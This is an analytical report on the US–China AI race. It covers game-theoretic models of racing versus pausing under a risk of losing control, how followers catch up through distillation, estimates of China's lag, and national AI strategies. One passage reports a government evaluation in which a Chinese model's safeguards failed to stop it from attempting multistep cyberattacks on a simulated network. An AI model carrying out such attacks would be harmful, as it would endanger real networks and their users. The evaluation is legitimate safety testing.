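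Cold War missiles illustrate the role of information in races between states. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while they had 40. South Africa avoided a race by hiding its nuclear weapons programme, which kept its rivals from knowing how far behind they were.

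Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases fit it but do not test it. The missile case fits only partly. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of its build-up came after it knew it was ahead, and ignorance of its position cannot explain that part.

### When pausing is in a state's own interest

Both of these models let states adjust safety by degrees. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives two states a simpler choice, to race or to pause. The prize is artificial superintelligence, which here means AI far above human ability, although the US government currently uses the term for AI in general. The leader faces a laggard, a state that is behind but may try to overtake.

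Four quantities decide what each state should do:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and economic size, combined into one number.
- The winner's advantage is how much better off a state is for developing the decisive system before its rival. It runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control is how bad a catastrophe would be for both states, compared with a value of 1 for winning safely.
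- Technological uncertainty is how far luck can outweigh the gap. It is the inverse of decisiveness, so an uncertainty of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10.

A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and one that races has a level of 0.85. Because of this difference, a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, and a state that races against a pausing rival adds 0.15 to its score.

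Suppose the gap and the uncertainty are both 0.1. If both states pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/uncertainty)), which is 73 per cent. If only the leader races, its lead grows to 0.25 and its chance of winning rises to 92 per cent. If only the laggard races, the leader falls 0.05 behind and its chance drops to 38 per cent. If both race, the speed gains cancel out and the leader's chance is still 73 per cent, but there is now a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

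Whether the leader should pause depends on what the laggard does and how bad losing control would be. The winner's advantage is set at 1 and the harm from losing control at C. If the laggard pauses, pausing is worth 0.73 to the leader and racing is worth 0.92 × (0.85 − 0.15C), so pausing is better once C exceeds 0.39. If the laggard races, pausing is worth 0.38 − 0.62 × 0.15C and racing is worth 0.73 × 0.85 − 0.15C, so pausing is better only if C exceeds 4.31, meaning that losing control is over four times as bad as winning safely is good.

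The cost must be higher for the laggard to pause than for the leader, whether its rival pauses or races, because the laggard is likely to lose if nobody cuts corners. The laggard should pause once the cost reaches 2.79 if the leader pauses, or 13.42 if the leader races.

These thresholds separate three of the four situations that Roussel and colleagues describe. In Preemption, below 2.79, the only stable outcome is for both states to race. In Trust, from 2.79 to 4.31, each state does best to do what the other does, whether that is pausing or racing. In Safe Harmony, above 4.31, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then does best to pause too.

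The remaining situation, Subversion, requires a larger gap. At a gap of 0.2 and a cost between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader is far enough ahead to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

The appendix to the model gives formulas for every threshold, so the example is easy to vary. The figures below are costs of losing control:

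| Gap | Uncertainty | Winner's advantage | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | below 2.79 | 2.79–4.31 | none | above 4.31 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | below 1.59 | 1.59–8.86 | none | above 8.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | below 1.35 | none | 1.35–3.56 | above 3.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | below 1.19 | 1.19–1.39 | none | above 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | below 1.65 | 1.65–2.71 | none | above 2.71 |

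More uncertainty and a smaller winner's advantage both make pausing attractive at lower costs. Roussel and colleagues say that Preemption dominates when the states are nearly level, but in this example an exact tie makes a joint pause stable at a lower cost than a gap of 0.1 between the states does. The tie also keeps a joint race stable up to a much higher cost. Equal rivals can therefore sustain a joint pause over the widest range of costs, but the range in which mistrust could lead them to race instead is also widest.

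A larger gap makes the leader more willing to pause. This gives some support to former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for racing, which is that a healthy lead would let the United States use part of it for safety. The plan's weakness is that the laggard may respond by using a risky technology before it has caught up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of another strategic model, this happens only if the laggard is fairly capable and the rivals are more than moderately hostile. Rendall and colleagues add that the leader would have to want to use its lead for safety, and they find little sign that the Trump administration would.

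The model makes pausing more attractive than a real moratorium would be, because when both states pause, one of them still wins the prize and its system is certain to be safe. A state that expected to win would gain less from a ban that kept superintelligence from everyone for decades, so the thresholds for accepting one would be higher. The formulas also assume that someone will succeed in building superintelligence, although Roussel and colleagues describe uncertainty partly as doubt about whether it is possible at all. They base the 15 per cent risk on surveys of researchers, but offer no measurement to support using the same figure for the gain in speed.

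Nobody has measured how much harm governments expect from losing control, either. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argue that governments expect more harm than they used to. They cite experts' open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 US executive order on AI, the Bletchley Declaration and the founding of the safety institutes. The evidence about experts and the public is reasonable. The evidence about governments mostly predates 2025, when the summits and institutes began to emphasize safety less.

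### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

In the model above, both states pause if the potential catastrophe is bad enough. Tan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* for the last stage of a race, when each state must decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does.

Suppose, for example, that deployment costs 1, has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and would do 20 in damage to each state if it went wrong. If it is safe, the state that deploys first wins a prize worth V and the other gets nothing. The first state therefore expects 0.8V − 0.2 × 20 − 1, or 0.8V − 5. The other expects −4, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe without a chance at the prize. Going first is better whenever V exceeds 1.25.

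The expected loss from catastrophe, 4, appears on both sides of this comparison and cancels out. The first state expects a net gain only if V exceeds 6.25. Between 1.25 and 6.25, it deploys despite expecting a loss, because it expects to lose more if it lets the rival deploy. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If the catastrophe caused a loss of 40 instead of 20, the lower limit would stay at 1.25 and the upper limit would rise to 11.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring deployment. For the same reason, Tan expects that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by sharing the prize.

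The result gets worse if each state trusts its own engineers more than the rival's. Suppose a state gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and the rival's 70 per cent. Even if the prize is worth nothing, it expects a payoff of −5 from deploying first and −6 from letting the rival do so. It would deploy purely to prevent a deployment it considers more careless, and the rival may well reason the same way.

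The size of the catastrophe cancels out only under the strong assumption that somebody is about to deploy an equally risky system whatever the state does. If the rival would also wait, waiting avoids the catastrophe, so its size matters. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the size matters even when the rival races, because a state that pauses keeps some chance of winning with a safe system. Tan acknowledges the contrast with a model from the research organisation RAND, which is set before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Two governments could therefore be open to a bargain early on but unable to reach one later, even if their view of the danger had not changed.

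Recent work on companies also suggests that shared danger can affect the decision to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high. In Gan's own model, three companies each count only part of the danger their speed creates. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 4 per cent.

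If the companies stopped competing for the prize but still ignored part of the danger, over 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk would close. The share is smaller if the starting risk is lower, or if the companies first take full account of the danger. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario, and set the strength of competition to make the companies race at the assumed speed. The figures therefore follow from that scenario. They also concern companies, whose commercial prize differs from a state's security.

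### Whether the winner gains a decisive advantage

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the winner's advantage matters as much as the danger. The model's thresholds depend on one ratio, the winner's advantage divided by one plus the harm from losing control. In the main example, a joint pause is stable whenever this ratio is below about 0.26. The ratio falls if states fear catastrophe more or care less about losing. A winner's advantage below 0.26 would make a joint pause stable even if losing control were no worse than getting nothing.

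Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the advantage would be decisive. Progress may be gradual, in which case a state would need to be many steps ahead to overpower its rivals. Supporters of racing tend to assume instead that a state past a certain threshold could overpower anyone with slightly weaker AI. A lead of many steps is hard to keep because extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up, and because rivals can learn from released models. Factories would also need time to turn better designs into large numbers of weapons.

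A rival that cannot catch up through research might steal the leading model. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum placed AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, on which only level 5 would stop a determined attack by a capable state. The rival would still need the skill to run and improve the stolen model. It could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres if it believed it was close to losing.

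A serious reply to the argument from gradual progress is that if AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, each generation could speed up the next, and a lead of a few months might become very large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this possibility and leave the question open. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that AI coding agents' role in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this process. But faster research does not by itself overcome nuclear deterrence. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat.

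The possibility of sabotage offers little reassurance, because it limits the winner's advantage by making war more likely. Rendall and colleagues doubt there would be a preventive attack while both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons and officials regard superintelligence as science fiction, but think one more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a state quicker to use its weapons in a crisis. Similarly, a government that believes the winner takes everything will behave as the models predict for a winner's advantage of 1, whatever the true value is.

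### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

People who think racing is unavoidable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this view by giving a state a payoff of 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races.

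They then lower the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1 to reflect risks such as loss of control, misuse and nuclear war. This does not change the game, because a state whose rival races still does better by racing than by holding back. They acknowledge that only the order of the payoffs matters, and that they are unsure what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Their case against racing depends more on the claim that a state can influence its rival's choice through cooperation or deterrence.

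In a trust dilemma, the best outcome for each state is that neither races, so a state would race only because it feared that the other was racing. Katzke and Futerman see AI competition this way. As Roussel and colleagues summarise it, they argue that a race increases the danger of great-power war and of losing control so much that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for a rational state.

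The worked example suggests that either view can be right, depending on the cost. Below a cost of 0.39, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.39 and 2.79, the leader would keep a bargain to pause but the laggard would break it, which fits neither view. From 2.79 upward, both states face a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs penalties that make racing unattractive, whereas in a trust dilemma, good evidence that the other side has paused may be enough. The model gives both states the same cost, but two governments might estimate it very differently, and each would have to guess the other's estimate.

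These arguments assume that the rival wants to win. Rendall and colleagues report little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that US-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story that China is racing. But China would have reason to hide such a programme, so its public behaviour is weak evidence of whether one exists. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is already racing.

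## Why states settle for staying close behind

A state can get most of the economic value of advanced AI without winning the race, by letting another state pay for the discoveries and having similar models some months later at much lower cost. China is the main example, although some of its leading developers do not want to stay second. A close follower also limits the leader, which can pause development alone only until the follower catches up.

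### How a follower catches up

Just knowing that something is possible helps other developers a great deal. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason through a problem at length before answering, several other developers built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months, although little information about it was public. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares this to the four-minute mile, which many runners managed once one had done it.

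Methods and knowledge spread from the leader to others through papers, staff, products and released models, a process called diffusion. Open-weight models speed this up because other developers can study and build on them directly. But the leader can also read a follower's papers and download its models, so Epoch AI doubts that copying methods could make up for having only a tenth of the leader's computing power.

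Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. China has gained some prominent people this way, including the chief executive of the start-up Moonshot AI, but most researchers of Chinese origin in America stay there. Of 100 who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to a study Qian cites in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

The most disputed method is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. The developer can choose prompts that target a particular skill, such as programming. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that many companies use distillation legitimately, for instance to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over developers that distill a competitor's model without permission.

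### What following saves and what it cannot provide

Leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American firms use more than half of their computing power for this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can skip much of this trial and error by training its model on answers from one that has already gone through it. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

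A follower also avoids some of the leader's failed experiments and can buy inputs later at a lower price. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the example of specialised datasets and practice environments for reinforcement learning. Frontier companies pay a premium for new ones, and months later the suppliers often sell them to more buyers for far less.

Distillation can help a follower only so much. Epoch AI's rough guess is that it lets a developer come close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Distilled models also perform much worse when they are very small. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a competition mathematics test. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 per cent. A follower still needs to do its own reinforcement learning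 to make a model reason well across many kinds of task.

A follower cannot get ahead by copying, because it can only copy what already exists. It also depends on the leader continuing to release its best models.

### A model of the follower's progress

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts the two sources of a follower's progress into one equation:

monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

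Capability is measured on a scale where 0 is AI that automates machine-learning engineering and 1 is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0 and the follower at −0.0585, the leader's level six months earlier. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month, so at the start it adds 0.106 × 0.0585, or 0.0062, a month to the follower's capability. The follower's own research adds 0.0014, so diffusion provides 81 per cent of its initial progress.

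If the leader halts, the follower would close the gap in under eight months at this initial pace. It cannot keep up that pace, because there is less left to copy as the gap narrows. With its own research stuck at 0.0014 a month, it would need almost 16 months. In Gan's model that research speeds up, since the follower's computing power doubles every six months and its better models help with the work. This brings the catch-up time down to 12 months, as the equation gives when solved month by month:

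| Months after the leader halts | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research | Diffusion's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0585 | 0.0062 | 0.0014 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.0384 | 0.0041 | 0.0018 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.0229 | 0.0024 | 0.0022 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0104 | 0.0011 | 0.0027 | 29% |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.0032 | 0% |

Gan took the six-month lag and the assumed 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the rates of diffusion and own research to reproduce them. The growth in computing power is also an assumption. The model's own result is that a follower can take twice its lag to catch up only if it relies heavily on the leader. The diffusion share is sensitive to the lag. In a simpler version with steady own research and the same 12-month catch-up time, the share is 94 per cent for a four-month lag and 58 per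 cent for an eight-month lag.

The 12-month catch-up time may be too long an estimate for China. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top US developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, as ChinaTalk reports. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would have a quarter of its research speed at equal capability, compared with 13 per cent in Gan's main example. At 27 per cent, the nearest case Gan calculates, diffusion's share falls to 61 per cent and the catch-up time to 9.1 months. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would need six months.

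The leader can risk a longer pause if its rival stays close by imitating it than if the rival stays equally close through its own research.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index and checks when American models first reached the level of the best Chinese model. It finds that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

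CAISI, the American testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading models, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months (CAISI, 2026). CAISI uses a method from school exams, with models as the students and tasks as the questions, to estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together.

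Most of that difference comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private test of translating code between programming languages, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so private tests are usually better evidence. CAISI has an official duty to represent American interests, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions.

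Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones instead of comparing countries. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the non-profit Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but Epoch AI found a similar gap, averaging four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's seven-month average covers a much longer period, so it does not conflict with this figure.

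A Chinese model looks strongest just after its release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

The lag has probably grown since the summer. In late November the best American model scored 65 on the same index and the best Chinese one 47, although Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind, and says new limits on renting chips and on distillation could lengthen the lag to nine months.

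| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | Best US and Chinese models, many tests | 7 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, including private tests | 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
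| Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |

Some accounts give the performance gap as a percentage instead. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. This does not contradict the other figures, because a small difference in score can still take many months to make up.

All the estimates in the table either date models by public release or cover only models that outsiders can test. American companies often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason, but describes that figure as its author's personal estimate. The lag also varies by skill. In July, British and American evaluators tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 software flaws, and it never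 gained full control of the target program. The strongest models gained full control using 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

### Whether China has chosen to follow

China's spending looks like that of a follower, which is how the consultancy BCG (2026) describes the country's approach. According to BCG, China's largest technology companies invested $63 billion of capital in 2025, while American ones invested more than $400 billion. The Chinese government puts more emphasis on the use of AI, and its "AI+" programme aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

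Low prices help at home and abroad. In May 2026, the top Chinese model cost $1.71 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), while the top American model cost $11.25. The saving per task can be much smaller because some Chinese models use more tokens. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

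Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in total downloads in late 2025. In August 2026 they made up seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Despite this popularity, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

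American companies and officials say that China owes its position largely to unauthorised distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models without permission. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Anthropic had traced over 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April the White House issued a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns". By September Anthropic had attributed more than 180 million messages over five months to five Chinese firms. The FBI and two other agencies also publicly accused Chinese developers.

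Daily Maverick's *The elephant in the room* (2026) objects that American companies routinely distil one another's models and that the Chinese firms used a public service and stole no code or model parameters. The objection to the word "theft" is fair, but it does not excuse the fake accounts.

It is less clear how much the copying matters. IFP estimates that America's computing power alone should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. Saif Khan, an analyst in Washington, told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. He has written for IFP, so the two estimates are probably not independent.

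*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation is useful but far from the main reason for Chinese progress. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain Kimi K3's results. There is little direct evidence on either side. IFP had to rely on a few published experiments, and outsiders cannot see what Chinese developers trained on.

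Some evidence suggests that the copying is planned. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* finds papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how to distil the reasoning of leading models. Some also describe ways to avoid detection, and many of those came from researchers linked to the armed forces, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The papers show that Chinese institutions want the technique, but not that the state has decided to remain second.

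Some Chinese developers want to do more than stay close behind. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Chinese media reported that he thought copying could narrow the gap but would make it hard to pull ahead, although another report said he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original.

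The government is also trying to end its dependence on foreign chips, and now requires state-funded data centres to use only domestic ones. This would make sense whether the state hoped to lead or only feared being cut off.

Even China's open-weight releases may be partly due to necessity. Dean Ball of OpenAI suggests that Chinese companies lack the computing power to serve many customers themselves, and know that few people would pay for a model below the frontier. On balance, following looks more like China's best option during a chip shortage than a settled preference for second place. If the shortage eased, its behaviour could change quickly.

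### Why a close follower makes the leader reluctant to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work could keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he also wanted to preserve the American lead, and warned that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, took a harder line. He estimated the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

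This reasoning doesn't specify when the leader can slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Some wanted stricter controls on chips and distillation first, so that America would be more comfortable slowing down later. Without an agreed threshold, a government can postpone the slowdown indefinitely, however large its lead.

Others think the leader has more room to slow down than it believes. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times China's computing power, and that one leading American developer could do research about 1.9 times as fast as an equally capable Chinese developer. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead and still match China's pace later. ChinaTalk adds that if learning from American models saves Chinese developers about six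 months, holding new models back for an extra six months would set those developers back by roughly as much, so the lead might hardly change.

Both arguments depend on keeping the models secure. Parrack concedes that the lead is an illusion if China can steal or distil most of it. Holding back a release gives more time for testing but does not slow the development of more capable systems inside the company.

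In Gan's model, a leader that slows down is never overtaken if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. This takes 0.86 per cent of the leader's computing power, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. A leader that devotes 0.5 per cent to research and 25 per cent to safety loses its lead after about 20 months. A slowdown that preserves the lead can still narrow it, leaving the leader less time to respond if the follower speeds up.

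Some safety rules backfire when only the leader adopts them. Gan tests a ceiling on monthly risk and a rule that researchers may use only older models to help build new ones. The ceiling lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, but raises the overall chance of a catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. The rule on older models lowers the leader's figure to 68 per cent and raises the overall figure to 87 per cent. The overall risk rises because both rules slow the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability.

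A complete 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, lowers the worldwide risk from 80 to 29 per cent. The starting risk comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan assumes that the danger from both countries ends when either reaches the final milestone. The comparison between strategies is more useful than the percentages. A leader acting alone does better to stop early for a limited time than to slow down near the end.

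Cutting off distillation would lengthen the time followers need to catch up, at least at first. Halving the rate of diffusion in the model raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Anthropic says its new defences have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. Resellers in China already offer access to Anthropic's models through foreign intermediaries. A follower that can no longer copy also has more reason to invest in its own research, which would continue if the leader stopped.

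### Whether safety spreads as readily as capability

Gan assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's. Nobody has measured this, but there are reasons to expect some delay. Distillers choose prompts for the skills they want. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from a MiniMax campaign focused on programming. Companies with closed models also keep some safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and a rival cannot acquire these by training on the model's answers.

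A joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The evaluators had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the results cannot be used to judge whose safeguards are better. But the test shows that a follower can develop a dangerous capability without effective safeguards against its misuse.

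Safety methods can also spread, since researchers publish many of them and the scientific report from Bletchley collects the evidence. But a follower may lack a reason to use them. A model that programs better attracts customers immediately, while much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people elsewhere. The problem extends beyond China, since companies in several countries failed to publish the safety frameworks they had promised.

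A leader that slows down alone still faces the danger from the follower's systems. In one of Gan's examples, the leader cuts research to 2.5 per cent of its computing power, the share that best balances risk against delay while keeping its lead. The chance of catastrophe is still 57 per cent, and the follower accounts for 33 percentage points of that.

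## How national strategies weigh safety against speed

Fear of a rival also affects domestic laws. An official describes a safety rule as a handicap in the race against a named competitor, and the government then drops the rule, delays it or makes it voluntary. For example, Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", as saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". But governments also weaken rules because of lobbying, missing technical standards or a general dislike of regulation, and talk of a race can make any of these reasons sound more urgent.

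### What the American and Chinese strategies aim for

*America's AI Action Plan*, the strategy the White House published in July 2025, describes a race for "global dominance" and argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. On that view, the United States has to win customers abroad as well as build the best models.

China's strategy spans several documents. The State Council's AI+ policy of August 2025 promotes the use of AI throughout the economy. The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan combine AI+ with a drive for breakthroughs in chips and basic software. Abiri reports that President Xi Jinping had stressed the same technologies in April 2025 at a study session of the Politburo, the party's leadership body.

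| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | Dominance in models, chips and standards | Self-reliance in core technologies such as advanced chips and basic software |
| Adoption | A "try-first" culture in industry, with schemes for testing AI tools quickly | Almost universal use of AI devices and agents by 2030 |
| Risk | Government tests of frontier models in partnership with developers; research on how models work | Xi's warning of unprecedented risks; a call for stronger AI governance |
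| Cooperation | An alliance of countries that use American technology; opposition to "burdensome" international rules | General principles for responsible AI; opposition to limits that could hold China back |

Both governments take some account of risk. The American plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. It asks CAISI, the government's testing centre, to check whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it does not require developers to take part. Its firmest rule against catastrophe applies to laboratories with federal research funding, which would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The government would enforce this rule rather than rely on promises.

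The plan attributes slow adoption partly to complex regulation and partly to a lack of clear standards for governing AI and reducing its risks. The second cause suggests that rules can also speed adoption, since a hospital may well hesitate to buy a system if nobody has agreed how to test it.

China's public goals mostly concern chips, software and the use of AI. This fits Rendall and colleagues' finding that China shows little public sign of racing to superintelligence, although Xi told officials in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. Abiri cautions that Beijing's deliberations are opaque, so outsiders have to infer motives from speeches and rule changes.

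The US and Chinese governments both prefer forms of cooperation that don't restrict their own developers. The White House complains that efforts at the UN, the OECD and the G7 have too often promoted heavy regulation or reflected the influence of Chinese companies. China's UN ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony, and China's delegate at the Bletchley summit insisted that every country has an equal right to develop AI.

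### The campaign against American state laws

Officials in Washington have repeatedly linked state AI laws to competition with China. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI race. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

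The administration then tried to act without Congress. In the Action Plan, it told federal agencies to limit some funding for states whose AI rules might make that funding less effective. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser at the time, said that 50 sets of state rules threatened to "stifle innovation and jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

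Sacks combined two complaints, one about differing state rules and one about competition with China. The cost of complying with 50 sets of rules would trouble companies even if China had no AI industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. A strict national law would solve that problem as well as a lax one. The White House asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard, so uniformity was not its only aim. Fear of China may explain why it wanted light rules, but so may the administration's general opposition to regulation.

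The campaign has achieved little so far. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* says key parts of the executive order were stalled in the spring of 2026, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main federal measures is a statute. Colorado did replace its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Those lawsuits explain the change more directly than competition with China does. Connecticut adopted a broad AI law the same year, although CCIA asked the governor to veto it.

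In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a compromise in Congress that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for binding federal duties. Their draft would require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

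Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Trahan began reworking the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

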